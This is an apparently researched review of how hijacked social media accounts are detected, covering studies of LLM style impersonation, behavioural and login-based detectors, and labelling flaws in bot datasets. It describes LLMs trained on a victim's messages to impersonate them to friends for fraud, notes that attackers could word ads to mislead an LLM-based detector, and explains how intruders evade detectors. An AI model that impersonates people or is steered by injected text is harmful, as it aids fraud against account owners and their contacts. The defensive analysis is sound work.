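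Prompting a language model to imitate someone's writing mostly fails to fool newer authorship verification methods. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) gave GPT-4o samples of people's emails, text messages or tweets and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in each person's style. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a procedure with several rounds of planning and voting, and tested the results on six verification methods. The methods rejected most of the imitations, and the fake tweets most firmly. The elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one.

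Two of the methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than genuine writing by other people. Zeng and Nini think this may be because the model's vocabulary was too varied, since real people repeat themselves more. If so, the methods were partly detecting AI-written text, and they might also reject an account's real owner who had used a chatbot.

The Twitter test also used a lot of text, about 2,000 words by the owner and 500 words to check. Under the 140-character limit at the time, 500 words would fill about 20 tweets. An intruder who posts one false news report leaves much less text to check.

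Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer models. Each model received three Amazon reviews by one person and wrote a review of a different kind of product, imitating that person's style. The test covered 100 reviewers, with two sets of samples and two prompts each, which gave 400 imitations per model. An imitation passed if its measured distance from the person's reviews was below the cut-off that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

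Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast passed 1.5%, and the other three models never passed. But Gemini copied many of its sentences from the writing samples. Under each prompt, its reviews contained about 700 exact matches with the samples, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same people. Gupta and Ishihara reasonably don't count this as imitating a style. A hijacker wouldn't care whether the text was copied or imitated, but a platform could easily search for copied sentences.

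The researchers had selected these 100 reviewers for their unusually consistent writing, and the most consistent were generally the easiest to imitate, so the pass rates might be lower for people in general. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reported a similar result with 50 bloggers. On its main measure of style, imitations by the open model Qwen 3 resembled the target's writing less than two different people's writing resembled each other.

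Attacks designed to mislead verification programs can succeed. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which attackers using only openly available models produced text that passed as the target's writing up to 78% of the time.

People are easier to fool than the best programs. Davoudi and colleagues also asked 12 Twitter users to rate AI-written tweets that imitated their style. The users said they would "probably" or "definitely" have written 168 of the 240 tweets (70%), even though they knew AI had written them. The researchers excluded seven other participants who failed to recognise their own real tweets, so a single tweet may contain little that identifies its author.

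Friends are harder to fool because they can ask questions. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people had three-minute text chats with someone they knew or with an AI posing as that person. A small open model trained on the person's old messages, with a memory system for facts about their life, passed as the real person in 44% of chats. The best model that was given instructions and a sample conversation instead of training, with the same kind of memory, passed in 25%. The real people passed in 71%. Participants knew they might be talking to an AI, but a hijacked user's friends usually have no such warning, so the deception might work more often in practice.

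An intruder who takes full control of an account may also get years of the owner's private messages. Shi and colleagues trained on similar material, and the computing cost them less than $5. A model trained this way could be useful for the frauds that UK police describe, in which the hijacker poses as the owner and asks friends for money. The messages have to convince only one friend for a few minutes, and they may be too short for a verification program to judge reliably.

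## What other changes in behaviour show that an account has changed hands?

An intruder who writes convincingly like the owner may still differ from the owner in other ways. Outsiders can see when an account posts, what it shares and, on some platforms, what it likes. The platform can also track which pages the user opens, how quickly they click, and which device and internet address they use.

### A test on 37 hacked Dutch accounts

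Nauta, Habib and van Keulen (2017), in *Detecting Hacked Twitter Accounts based on Behavioural Change*, tested a detector on real hijackings, using only public data. To find victims, they searched a collection of billions of Dutch tweets for posts from 2014 and 2015 containing phrases such as "ben gehackt" ("I've been hacked"). The search returned 18,746 tweets, but many were jokes, retweets or complaints about other platforms, so they picked out the genuine cases by hand. Some owners had already deleted the intruder's tweets, and Twitter had suspended other accounts, which left 37 hacked users with 983 tweets by intruders. They added 67 random Dutch users for comparison.

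Some of the intruders' tweets were automated spam. Others came from people who knew the owner and wanted to embarrass them.

The detector compares each tweet with a profile of the owner's earlier tweets. For the app, language, links and retweets, it calculates anomaly scores much as COMPA does. It handles the time of day differently. It divides the day into two-hour intervals and calculates

score = (M − c) / (M + (M − c)),

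where c is the number of earlier tweets in the same interval and M is the average for all the intervals the owner has used. If c is at least M, the score is 0. One user in the study had posted 842 tweets across ten intervals, so M was 84.2. A new tweet at 11 p.m., when the owner had posted 42 times before, would score 42.2/126.4, or 0.33. COMPA's formula would give 0.95, which seems far too high for a time at which the owner had posted so often.

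The detector also scores how many tweets the account sent that day. For the same user, a day with five tweets would score 0.96, because only 18 of the 840 entries in the profile were for busier days.

A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the scores, then decides whether an intruder wrote the tweet. The researchers tested it on 983 hacked tweets and 2,715 ordinary ones, adding one signal at a time:

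| Signals used | Hacked tweets missed | Ordinary tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 131 | 220 |
| + links | 78 | 22 |
| + app | 20 | 17 |
| + tweets per day | 18 | 9 |
| + time of day | 11 | 10 |
| + retweets | 10 | 14 |

With all six signals, the detector caught 99% of the hacked tweets and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the ordinary ones. Most of the improvement came from the first three signals.

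### Why the 99% is less impressive than it sounds

The 983 tweets came from only 37 accounts, an average of 27 each, and spam tweets from one takeover tend to resemble one another. The researchers split the tweets into ten parts, trained the tree on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each part. They don't say whether they kept each account's tweets in the same part. If they didn't, the tree was often tested on tweets by an intruder whose other tweets were in its training data.

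A platform needs to know what share of takeovers the detector would catch, and 37 is a small sample for estimating that. Even if it had caught all 37, that would not rule out a fairly high miss rate, because a detector that missed 8% of takeovers would still have about a 5% chance of catching 37 in a row.

Many of these takeovers were also easy to spot because most of the intruders' tweets weren't in Dutch. A version of the detector that judged each tweet without the owner's history was still right 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the full version, though using the history reduced the number of errors from 69 to 24. The researchers found only two spam tweets in Dutch, and the detector missed both. It might do much worse for owners who write in English, since a lot of spam is in English too.

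The way the team found victims probably also made the hijackings in the sample easier to detect. In every case, the victim or a friend had noticed the hijacking and mentioned it in public, so the data could not include takeovers that nobody noticed.

In practice, a much larger share of the detector's flags would also be false alarms than in the test. Intruders wrote 27% of the tweets there. If they wrote one in 1,000, only about 16% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

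Nauta and colleagues describe their method as real-time detection, but the tweets-per-day signal seems to count all the tweets sent on a given day, a total that isn't known when the first spam tweet appears. They also conclude that their detector makes fewer errors than COMPA, but they misread COMPA's results. They give 12,382 as the number of compromised accounts in its data, whereas that is how many accounts COMPA's developers judged it had wrongly flagged. The two detectors ran on different data, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

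A similar method seems to work on the Chinese platform Weibo. *基于多元特征的微博被劫持账户检测* (roughly, "Detecting hijacked Weibo accounts from multiple features", 2019) combined six behavioural signals with a decision tree and reported a precision of 97.5%. As in the Dutch study, that figure depends on how common hijacked accounts were in the test.

### How much does an account normally change?

Another approach is to measure how much an account's behaviour varies over time, without deciding in advance which changes are suspicious. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, from March 2026, does this in five steps:

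1. Write the account's activity as a string of symbols. T stands for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause, so p.T.r means a reply, a post and a repost with long pauses between them. A second string records what the posts contain, such as text, links, hashtags, pictures or mentions.
2. Cut the strings into segments, either after every pause of more than an hour, at the end of each week, or every four symbols.
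3. Measure how much each segment differs from the previous one, or from all the earlier ones together.
4. Count how many of the differences fall into each of ten ranges between 0 and 1. The ten counts for actions and ten for content describe the account.
5. Find the labelled accounts with the most similar counts, and give the new account the label that most of them have.

The researchers tried two ways of measuring the difference between segments. One counts the symbols and ignores their order. The other relies on file compression, which makes a file smaller by storing repeated patterns only once. If C(s) is the compressed size of segment s, the difference between s₁ and s₂ is

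(C(s₁s₂) − min(C(s₁), C(s₂))) / max(C(s₁), C(s₂)),

where s₁s₂ is the two segments joined together. Suppose they compress to 40 and 50 bytes separately and to 60 bytes together. The difference is (60 − 40)/50 = 0.4. If they had nothing in common, the joined segments would take about 90 bytes and the difference would be close to 1.

People's accounts changed by moderate amounts, with most differences between 0.1 and 0.3. Some bots hardly changed at all, while others changed drastically, possibly because someone had given them a new purpose. The study reports the results as F1 scores, with a maximum of 1:

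| Test | Behaviour change | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|
| 32,056 bots and 42,773 people | 0.86 | 0.92 (Botometer) |
| 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT and 1,140 people | 0.94 | 0.99 (shared reposts or similar timing) |
| 32 influence operations and ordinary users discussing the same topics | 0.88 on average | 0.76 (similar timing) |

The last result is the most promising, although scores for individual operations ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. The program classified each account using the labels of all the others in the same test, including other members of the same operation. The result therefore shows that the method can find more members of an operation that investigators have already partly identified. The researchers also chose the best settings after seeing the scores, which would make the method look somewhat better than it is.

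None of the tests used accounts known to be hijacked, and the method as it stands might miss many of them. The bot test used up to 300 tweets per account, which would make about 75 groups of four. If the method compares each group with the previous one, a brief takeover would show up in only two of the 74 comparisons, one at its start and one at its end. The other 72 would compare tweets by the same user. The final counts also don't include when each change happened, so the program can't distinguish one abrupt break from occasional unusual days. Comparing each group with the account's whole earlier history should work better, because every group of the intruder's tweets would then differ from the owner's. A takeover detector would also need to keep the differences in order and look for a sudden jump.

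### What people click on

Earlier studies found that browsing, which leaves no public trace, made up more than 90% of what users did on social networks. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Profiling Online Social Behaviors for Compromised Account Detection*, tested whether the way people browse and click could identify them. The figures below come from Ruan's thesis, *Rethinking Privacy and Security Mechanisms in Online Social Networks*, which also describes the research.

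The researchers recruited 50 Facebook users, 22 of them graduate students, who installed a browser extension that recorded their clicks for about three weeks. Each user's profile had eight parts. Four covered actions that other people could see, such as what the user did first after logging in and how quickly they completed each step. The other four covered browsing that other people couldn't see, including which pages the user opened, in what order and for how long.

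People could differ greatly. One user mostly looked at profile pages and averaged 4.4 seconds between steps when posting or commenting, while another preferred the homepage and averaged 2.3 seconds.

To compare new activity with the owner's profile, the program calculates

D = √(w₁E₁² + w₂E₂² + … + w₈E₈²),

where each E is the difference in one part of the profile and each w is a weight. The parts in which the owner is most consistent get the highest weights. Nobody behaves identically every day, so the program first measures how much the owner's own sessions differ from one another. It raises an alarm only if D exceeds that average by at least two standard deviations.

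The researchers used the other participants as intruders. The program missed 7.8% of the intruders with profiles built from about ten hours of activity, but only 0.5% with more than 13 hours. It made no errors when the researchers restricted the test to people with data for at least seven of the eight parts, but fewer people qualified.

These figures cover only missed intruders. The thesis puts false alarms below 3%, but this comes from the choice of two standard deviations rather than from a count of how often the program wrongly flagged an owner. The estimate also depends on the owner's variation following a regular pattern and on a few profiles being enough to measure it.

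The amount of activity required is a bigger problem. The least active participant used Facebook for only half an hour in three weeks, and many hijackers do not stay for hours. Someone who posts two advertisements and leaves gives the detection program very few clicks to compare. But a bot that posts without opening any pages would stand out if the owner always browses first. Ruan recommends leaving out shared accounts, because their behaviour varies too much, and company pages, which may post only advertisements or news and so behave more like spammers than like ordinary users. The method would therefore probably be of little use for a news agency's account like the one hijacked in 2013.

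### Comparing an account with everyone else

In *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*, Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues (2014) looked for unusual patterns of Facebook likes. They collected likes that were publicly visible at the time, but designed the detector for Facebook itself, which had the complete records.

Their method, principal component analysis, finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a large table. Suppose the table records only each person's weekday and weekend likes, and the main pattern is two weekday likes for every weekend like. Someone with 20 weekday and 10 weekend likes fits this pattern exactly, despite being very active. For someone with 3 weekday and 9 weekend likes, the closest point that fits the pattern is 6 and 3, so the differences are −3 and 6. The anomaly score is the sum of their squares, 9 + 36 = 45.

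The real tables had many more columns. One recorded the number of likes on each day over six months, another recorded the number in each of 224 page categories, and a third recorded how varied each day's likes were. For each table, the program kept the five most important patterns and flagged accounts that fitted them badly. It didn't need any labelled examples of hijacked accounts.

To find hijacked accounts for the test, the researchers ran a malicious browser add-on called Febipos.A on an isolated computer and recorded its instructions for ten days in August 2013. The add-on could like pages, post and send messages from a victim's Facebook account. The team then looked for users who had liked a page and joined an event that the add-on promoted, and had also posted one of two suspicious messages. This combination makes it likely that their computers were infected, though nobody confirmed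 it.

The detector was far less successful with these accounts than with the others:

| Type of account | Accounts tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts behind likes bought from sellers | 3,254 | 2,987 (92%) |
| Users who traded likes with one another | 902 | 269 (30%) |
| Probably hijacked | 1,040 | 171 (16%) |
| All | 5,196 | 3,427 (66%) |

The paper's summary gives the overall figure of 66%, which is a poor guide to hijacked accounts because most of the test accounts belonged to like sellers. The 171 flagged accounts produced 64% of the hijacked group's likes, but this includes likes by the owners. Viswanath and colleagues found that the hijacked accounts they missed were hard to distinguish from normal ones, probably because the add-on had not yet done much with them and the owners' activity hid the add-on's.

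The reported false positive rate of 0.3% is also too low. The program flagged about 3.3% of the normal users, but the researchers subtracted three percentage points because Facebook estimated that roughly 3% of its accounts broke the rules. The normal users in this test were members of computer science groups and friends of the researchers, who chose them partly because such people were less likely to have fake or infected accounts. The false positive rate for this group was probably closer to 3%.

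Because the method compares an account with other users rather than with its own past, it can't distinguish an account that has changed hands from one that was always unusual. Facebook seems to have used further evidence to decide what to do about the flagged accounts. By June 2014, it had removed about 80,000 of the 134,000 likes from the 171 accounts flagged as hijacked, but only three of the accounts themselves.

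### Logins, devices and sessions

When someone logs in, the platform can record their browser, device and internet address, which gives an approximate location. Like COMPA's developers, Nauta and colleagues suggested adding internet addresses to their detector.

An unfamiliar login location is weak evidence on its own. Ruan notes that the location checks used by large social networks were imprecise and often raised false alarms. The owner may be on holiday or using a service that hides their location. A location check can also miss a hijacking, since a former partner who guesses the password may live in the same town. A platform can respond to weak evidence without locking the account, for example by emailing the owner the time and place of the login, as Google does.

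Some takeovers don't involve a new device. Febipos.A worked inside the victim's own browser and used the login stored there, so Facebook would have seen its likes coming from the owner's usual computer and internet address. Posts through an authorised app normally come from the app company's servers, so their internet address doesn't show where the person behind them is.

Login records are more useful when a platform compares many accounts. If one device logs in to 300 accounts that have never shared a device before, the people logging in are probably not the accounts' owners. *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (2025) describes a system for banks that connects sessions sharing an account, device or internet address, whereas the usual systems judge each session separately. The same approach should work for social networks, although operators can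 make accounts harder to link by sending each login through a different household's internet connection.

A platform may also be able to act before an intruder posts anything. Ripeanu, Beznosov and colleagues (2018) developed an early warning system that uses records of account activity to predict which accounts attackers are likely to compromise. The platform could then ask those users to change their passwords.

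### Could a language model weigh the evidence?

A business account gives the platform further clues, because an intruder who wants to run advertisements on it may first add a new administrator. *Language Model System for Account Compromise Detection via Multi-Signal Business Graph Reasoning* (2026) proposes using a language model to analyse such clues together. The anonymous paper appeared on 29 June on Technical Disclosure Commons, where people publish inventions, often to prevent others from patenting them.

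The proposed system starts with accounts that do something new, such as advertising a website they have never promoted before. It collects the account's details, its old and new advertisements, recent changes to its administrators and other activity, and converts them to text. The model receives this text with a list of signs that point towards or away from a takeover. It outputs a yes or no on whether the account has been taken over, with an explanation, and may add a confidence score. The platform then chooses a milder or stricter response depending on the risk, ideally before the intruder has made any money.

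A second anonymous proposal from the same day, *Neuro-Symbolic Business Account Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and Inductive Knowledge Discovery* (2026), lets the model look up evidence itself. Separate rules learned from past cases can then confirm or override its decision.

Both abstracts describe a design, and neither reports a test. The idea is plausible, since a language model could consider explanations that a fixed formula would miss. But a company that hires a new advertising agency may also add an administrator, promote a new website and change the style of its advertisements in the same week. The model would need evidence to tell the agency from a thief, such as a contract or a reply from the owner, and rewriting the existing signals as text doesn't provide it. The text of the suspicious advertisements also becomes part of the model's instructions, so an attacker could try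 to word them to mislead it. A useful test would compare the model with a simpler program that had the same evidence, on cases where the platform later learned who controlled the account.

### What outsiders have lost since 2022

For years, a label under every tweet showed the app used to post it, such as "Twitter for iPhone". Twitter removed the label over the weekend of 17 and 18 December 2022. Elon Musk, the company's new owner, had called it a "waste of screen space & compute", according to Newsweek. Researchers could still get this information through Twitter's API, which lets other programs request data, until the company removed it there too on 20 December, according to X's *Changelog*.

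A change in the app used to post was the most useful single signal in COMPA. In the Dutch study, adding this signal to language and links reduced the total number of errors from 100 to 37. Outsiders can no longer see which app sent a new tweet, so they can't run either detector on new tweets in its original form. X presumably still knows which app sent each post, so it could still use such a detector itself.

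Researchers soon lost their free access as well. From January 2021, approved academics could search Twitter's full archive and collect up to 10 million tweets a month. Twitter ended free access to the API in February 2023 and introduced paid plans in March, as The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) reports. According to Nieman Lab, the $100 plan allowed only 10,000 tweets a month, and plans for larger projects started at $42,000 a month.

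On the $100 plan, collecting the roughly 87,000 tweets in the Dutch study would have taken about nine months, and collecting COMPA's 1.4 billion more than 11,000 years. Even the Dutch study would have been hard to repeat, because the researchers first had to search billions of tweets to find 37 victims. They also watched for new complaints in real time so they could save the intruder's tweets before the owner deleted them.

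Bluesky makes some of this research possible again. Anyone can follow a free live stream of its public activity, including posts, likes, follows and deletions. Researchers can use it to study changes in language, links, timing and frequency, to turn each account's actions into a string of symbols, or to look for unusual patterns of likes. If they save the stream, they can also keep an intruder's posts after the owner deletes them. But Bluesky's standard post format, at least as of 2025, doesn't include the posting app, and the stream doesn't include users' clicks, devices or internet addresses.

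Open data would also have been of limited use against the hijackings of 2026, because most of the accounts were old and dormant. An account with six posts from two years ago has too little history for a reliable profile. The clearest public sign of a hijacking would be sudden activity, but that also happens when an owner comes back. Bluesky itself could check whether the login came from a device the owner had used before, though after two years the owner may have a new phone.

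## Why does a mixed history make these accounts hard to classify?

Most bot detectors give an account one label based on its profile and the posts visible at a single moment. This works for an account that one operator has run since it was created. A hijacked account has been run by at least two people, so its label depends on how much each posted, whose posts are still visible and when the detector was run.

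### Averages hide a short takeover

Suppose an owner has written 3,000 posts, 20% of them with links, and an intruder then adds 60 posts that all contain links. The share of posts with links across the whole history rises only to 21.6% (660 of 3,060), which is too small a change to look suspicious, even though the share in the last 60 posts is 100%.

Looking only at recent posts helps, but the result then depends on when the account is checked. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) explains that Botometer scored an account on its 200 latest tweets and on tweets that mentioned it. Just after the takeover in this example, 60 of those 200 tweets would be the intruder's, and 44% would contain links. The share with links would stay at about 44% until the owner had written another 140 posts, because each new post would push out one of the owner's older ones. At five posts a day, the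 account would look unusual for four weeks after the intruder had left.

Botometer's scores ran from 0 to 1, and Yang and colleagues say that accounts with both human and bot characteristics could score around 0.5. An owner who schedules some posts could get the same score as a hijacking victim. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that software wrote half of the posts, or that there is a 50% chance that the account was hijacked.

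When a hijacker controls an account for a long time, an average over the account's whole history may reveal the hijacker but misrepresent the owner. In *Characterizing Retweet Bots*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021) studied accounts from an earlier experiment, in which a researcher posted deliberately dull tweets from a new account with no followers and paid sellers for 100 retweets of each. Any account that retweeted them was therefore almost certainly working for a seller. In October 2020, 862 of these accounts were still on Twitter, and retweets made up 91% of their posts, compared with 34% for accounts that other researchers had labelled human.

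Nearly all of this activity took place between March and August 2017. On 25 August, 379 of the accounts were active, but only 17 were active the next day. Most of the accounts dated from 2009 to 2013, so an account opened in 2011 would have been a bot for about six months of its almost ten years. Elmas and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask both whether an account is a bot and when.

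Most of the 862 accounts were probably hijacked. They were not opened in large batches, unlike a related group of 5,332 suspended accounts, 70% of which were created within four days in October 2013. Some owners also tweeted that they had been hacked. The evidence is weaker for many of the others. Only 322 of the 862 had visible tweets of their own from before March 2017. Twitter let researchers download only the latest 3,200 tweets per account, but that limit affected just 263 accounts, so it can't explain why all the other 540 had none.

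### Deleted posts leave only one side of the history

A snapshot of an account contains only the posts that haven't been deleted. The operators who faked trends in Turkey deleted their tweets, which left only the owner's posts. The researchers' decoy account sent about three such tweets a day. If each stayed up for ten minutes, one was visible only about 2% of the time. Even a snapshot taken during that time would probably have contained only one of them among 200 tweets.

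Elmas and colleagues note that Botometer could not detect these accounts for this reason. Detectors designed for compromised accounts would also miss them unless those detectors considered deleted tweets. Another group had tried to infer deletions by looking for accounts that had recently tweeted a lot but had few tweets in total. That might reveal someone who had deleted years of old posts, but deleting a tweet after ten minutes barely changes either number.

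Victims can also hide a takeover by deleting the intruder's posts. One owner in the retweet study complained of trying to delete all the intruder's retweets and still having more than 2,000 tweets. If that owner had deleted all the retweets, a later snapshot would have shown an ordinary account.

If the intruder deletes the owner's posts, as may have happened to some of the accounts with new identities that Elmas found, the remaining posts may look like those of a purpose-built bot. A classifier would then have no earlier behaviour to compare with the new posts, although the account's creation date might still be years earlier.

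### Real friends can make an intruder look trustworthy

Some detectors classify an account by its connections. They may start with accounts known to be real and count a connection to them as evidence that another account is real, because fake accounts usually have trouble connecting with real users. But someone who hijacks an account also gets its owner's connections. Elmas and colleagues argue, without having tested it, that the Turkish accounts would confuse such detectors.

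The retweet study offers some evidence that these accounts are hard to classify. It found no case of one retweet bot following another, so a detector that looked for bots following one another would have found nothing. About a quarter of the 862 accounts also had more followers than accounts they followed, whereas some earlier work assumed that bots usually have fewer.

Connections can still help a platform decide which accounts to check. Thomas and colleagues found that in the 2013 outbreaks, users who followed many hijacked accounts were more likely to be hijacked themselves. A detector that treated those users as members of a bot network would be flagging them only because their friends had been hijacked. The platform would do better to warn them about the link their friends had posted.

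### An intruder's posts can become normal

An account's behavioral profile has to change over time, or it would keep flagging an owner who had bought a new phone. But if each new post becomes part of the profile, the intruder's habits gradually become normal for the account.

COMPA's rule for posting apps shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose an owner has sent 100 posts from one app, and an intruder starts to use a second. Under the rule, with the average corrected as before, the scores change like this:

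| Intruder's posts already in the profile | Average posts per app | Score of the intruder's next post | Score of a post from the owner's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 75 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 99 | 99.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 125 | 0 | 0.60 |

After the intruder has posted 50 times, a message from the intruder's app scores 1 − 50/150, or 0.67. After 100 posts, both apps are equally common and neither looks suspicious. If the intruder keeps posting while the owner is silent, the owner's usual app eventually becomes the suspicious one. After 150 posts, a message from that app scores 1 − 100/250, or 0.60.

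The follower scheme that made its members tweet every four hours would have posted 100 tweets from each account in about 17 days. COMPA normally used only an account's latest 400 tweets, so after a hijacker with full control had posted 400 times, none of the owner's tweets would have been left in that sample.

Leaving suspicious posts out of the profile would prevent this, but posts from an owner's new phone would then always look suspicious. A platform could wait a month before adding new habits, which would help if the owner reported the takeover in that time. It wouldn't have helped the Turkish victims who never saw the deleted tweets. Asking the owner to confirm a new app is safer, if the request goes to an email address or device that the account used before the change.

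### Some accounts have no single normal pattern

A dormant account's normal pattern may be years out of date, so its owner's return can look like a takeover. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Botometer sometimes struggled with inactive accounts because they had too little data, and Elmas and colleagues report that it consistently classified them as bots. Botometer could therefore mislabel a quiet account as a bot before anyone had hijacked it, and might label it correctly after a takeover only because it had been inactive.

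An account run by a team, as *The Guardian*'s probably was, has several normal patterns of behavior. A detector could build a separate profile for each staff member. An intruder might match none of these profiles, but a new employee would not match any of them either.

A change of job can alter an account as much as a hijacking does. Someone who leaves a newspaper for a charity may start writing about new subjects, to new people and from a new office computer in the same week. An account may change even more when it is sold.

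Even a detector that always identified the writer correctly couldn't show whether the owner had agreed to a change of writer, so that has to be checked separately.

### Finding out who was really hacked

Many researchers therefore rely on what owners say. For *Sorry, I was hacked*, Zangerle and Specht (2014) collected 1.23 million tweets from December 2012 to July 2013 that contained "account" and either "hacked" or "compromised". Many of these tweets weren't from victims. For example, the number jumped when intruders took over the accounts of Burger King and the Associated Press.

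The researchers sorted 2,500 tweets by hand and used them to train a program to identify tweets by people writing about their own Twitter accounts. After removing retweets and duplicates, they ran it on 859,214 tweets, and it selected 358,639. In testing, it selected 86% of the relevant tweets but also wrongly selected 21% of the others. If those error rates held for the whole collection, about a third of the selected tweets were about something else.

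A second program sorted these tweets by how the victim had reacted. About 14% apologised for private messages that the intruder had sent. Spam sent only through private messages leaves nothing suspicious in the public timeline, so a detector that reads public posts would miss it. In another 10%, the "hacker" was a friend or relative, who might have picked up an unattended phone. Anyone building a dataset has to decide whether to include such cases, because they involve unauthorised use of an account but provide little information about organised spam or bots.

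Self-reports also miss many victims. Of the 862 accounts in the retweet study, only 33 had owners who had visibly tweeted that they had been hacked, which is 4%, or 10% if only the 322 accounts with earlier tweets had been hijacked. Owners can't report a takeover they haven't noticed, and several of the Turkish victims learned of theirs from researchers. Others have lost access, given up on the account or deleted the announcement along with the spam. Zangerle and Specht also removed all tweets that weren't in English.

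Some account owners also claim to have been hacked when they weren't. Chipotle did this for publicity, and anyone who regrets an offensive post has a reason to blame an intruder. A search for claims of hacking would wrongly count these accounts as compromised, and the detector would be trained on the owners' own posts as if an intruder had written them.

Friends sometimes notice a takeover first. Zangerle and Specht gave an example of a user warning a friend about a possible hack, but their program was meant to discard such messages. In *A Peer-Based Approach on Analyzing Hacked Twitter Accounts*, Murauer, Zangerle and Specht later explored whether the reactions of a victim's contacts could help with detection. This could find victims who are unaware of the takeover, but not those whose friends have also stopped using the platform or never saw the posts.

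The kind of intruder also matters. *Understanding compromised accounts on Twitter* (2017) found that two types of hacker took over accounts, and that their posts tended to follow several common themes. If nearly all the labelled examples involve advertising, a good test result is weak evidence that the detector would find a prank or political propaganda.

### What bot datasets do with hijacked accounts

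The 14 datasets that Yang and colleagues list as training data for Botometer's fourth version contain only "bots" and "humans". The labels for a hijacked account therefore depend on how the researchers built each dataset. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, describe several labelling methods, some of which would treat the same victim in opposite ways:

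| Dataset | How researchers assigned labels | Likely label for a hijacked account |
|---|---|---|
| yang-2013 | Accounts spamming known malicious links were bots | Bot, if the intruder posted enough of those links |
| celebrity-2019 | Verified celebrities were human | Human |
| twibot-2020 | Paid workers judged accounts, but verified ones automatically counted as human | Human if verified, otherwise either |

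The retweet study found a real example of such a conflict. The 862 accounts had all sold retweets, and most had probably been hijacked. An existing dataset of accounts that discussed the stock market labelled 664 of them as bots and 133 as humans, and did not include the other 65. Botometer's developers used that dataset for training, so the tool's training examples of both bots and humans probably included hijacked accounts.

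A classifier trained on hijacked accounts labelled "bot" may learn to associate bots with a real person's biography, old friends and long periods of inactivity. Elmas and colleagues suggest that Botometer may have labelled inactive accounts as bots because its training data included accounts that had fallen silent after a takeover. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining Botometer without those accounts.

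A classifier trained on the purpose-built bots in these datasets can also learn to treat old accounts as genuine. Hays and colleagues found that a few yes-or-no questions, including one about the account's creation date, correctly classified 91% of the accounts in a 2011 dataset. The dataset's developers had used decoy accounts to attract spammers, and few of the spam accounts they caught were more than a month old when collection began. In twibot-2020, checking only whether an account was verified gave 82% accuracy. A hijacked account that was already old and verified would pass both checks.

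A classifier trained on several datasets can still do poorly on a new one. Hays and colleagues trained a classifier on nine of ten datasets and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on bots and humans) was between 52% and 62% on seven of the datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The other three shared data or collection methods with the training sets.

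The word "bot" doesn't always mean an automated account in these datasets. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) notes that in 2019 the largest group of bots in Botometer's public training data consisted of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010. The researchers who collected these accounts called them "content polluters" and didn't claim they were automated. Responding to critics in general, Yang and colleagues say the datasets contain many typical bots, enough to build a useful tool. That is a reasonable defence of Botometer as a detector of typical bots, but it doesn't cover hijacked accounts, which aren't typical.

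### Old labels on new data

A label can also become wrong after researchers have assigned it. *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (2023) criticises the assumption that an account's label is permanent. Twitter's rules allowed researchers to share only account numbers and labels, so anyone reusing a dataset had to download the accounts again. If an account was hijacked in 2017 and its owner later recovered it, someone downloading it in 2020 might have paired the owner's recent posts with the old label "bot".

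Botometer now has a similar problem because its current version provides scores based on data collected before June 2023, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*. If someone hijacked an account in 2025, its stored score would still describe the account before the takeover. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* says that users can calculate new scores if they supply the data, but they would first have to obtain the new posts.

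Permanently labelling accounts as bots distorts estimates of how many bots there are at a given time. Of the 862 accounts in the retweet study, 758 were active in August 2017, the busiest month, but no more than 40 were active on any day after 26 August. If researchers count all 862 as bots, they get the same number for 2015, 2017 and 2020. A study of an event in 2015 would then count hundreds of accounts as bots before anyone had used them that way.

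Researchers often remove suspected bots from their data before studying elections or the spread of false news. Removing these 862 accounts entirely would discard at least 31,847 tweets from before March 2017, many of them probably by the real owners. Keeping the 133 that were labeled human in the stock market dataset would mean counting retweets that customers had paid for as public opinion.

### Label the account, the period or the post?

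Researchers can avoid some of these errors by labelling something smaller than an account:

| What gets a label | Main advantage | Main problem with hijacked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole account | Cheap, and enough for most purpose-built bots | It is wrong for part of the history |
| A period | Separates the takeover from the owner's earlier and later posts | Someone has to find the start and end, and the owner may also post in between |
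| Each post or other action | Still works under shared control | It needs many more labels, and nobody can label a post that has disappeared |
| No fixed label, only a probability that control has changed | Allows for uncertainty and new evidence | Someone has to check the probabilities against known cases |

Labeling an account by period works well when the intruder has full control. It works less well for the retweet accounts, 184 of which also posted 4,708 tweets of their own between March and August 2017. These apparently included the owners' complaints about being hacked. Labeling the whole period "bot" would cover those complaints as well as the intruder's retweets.

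Labelling each post, as Nauta and colleagues did with the hacked Dutch accounts they studied, solves that problem. It is probably the best choice for training and testing a detector, as long as all the posts from one takeover stay together in either the training or the test data. Likes and follows need labels too, because some intruders never write anything.

A platform that has to decide what to do needs a probability. It can update that probability with each new piece of evidence, using Bayes' rule:

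new odds of a takeover = old odds × (chance of the evidence if an intruder is in control ÷ chance of the evidence if the owner is in control)

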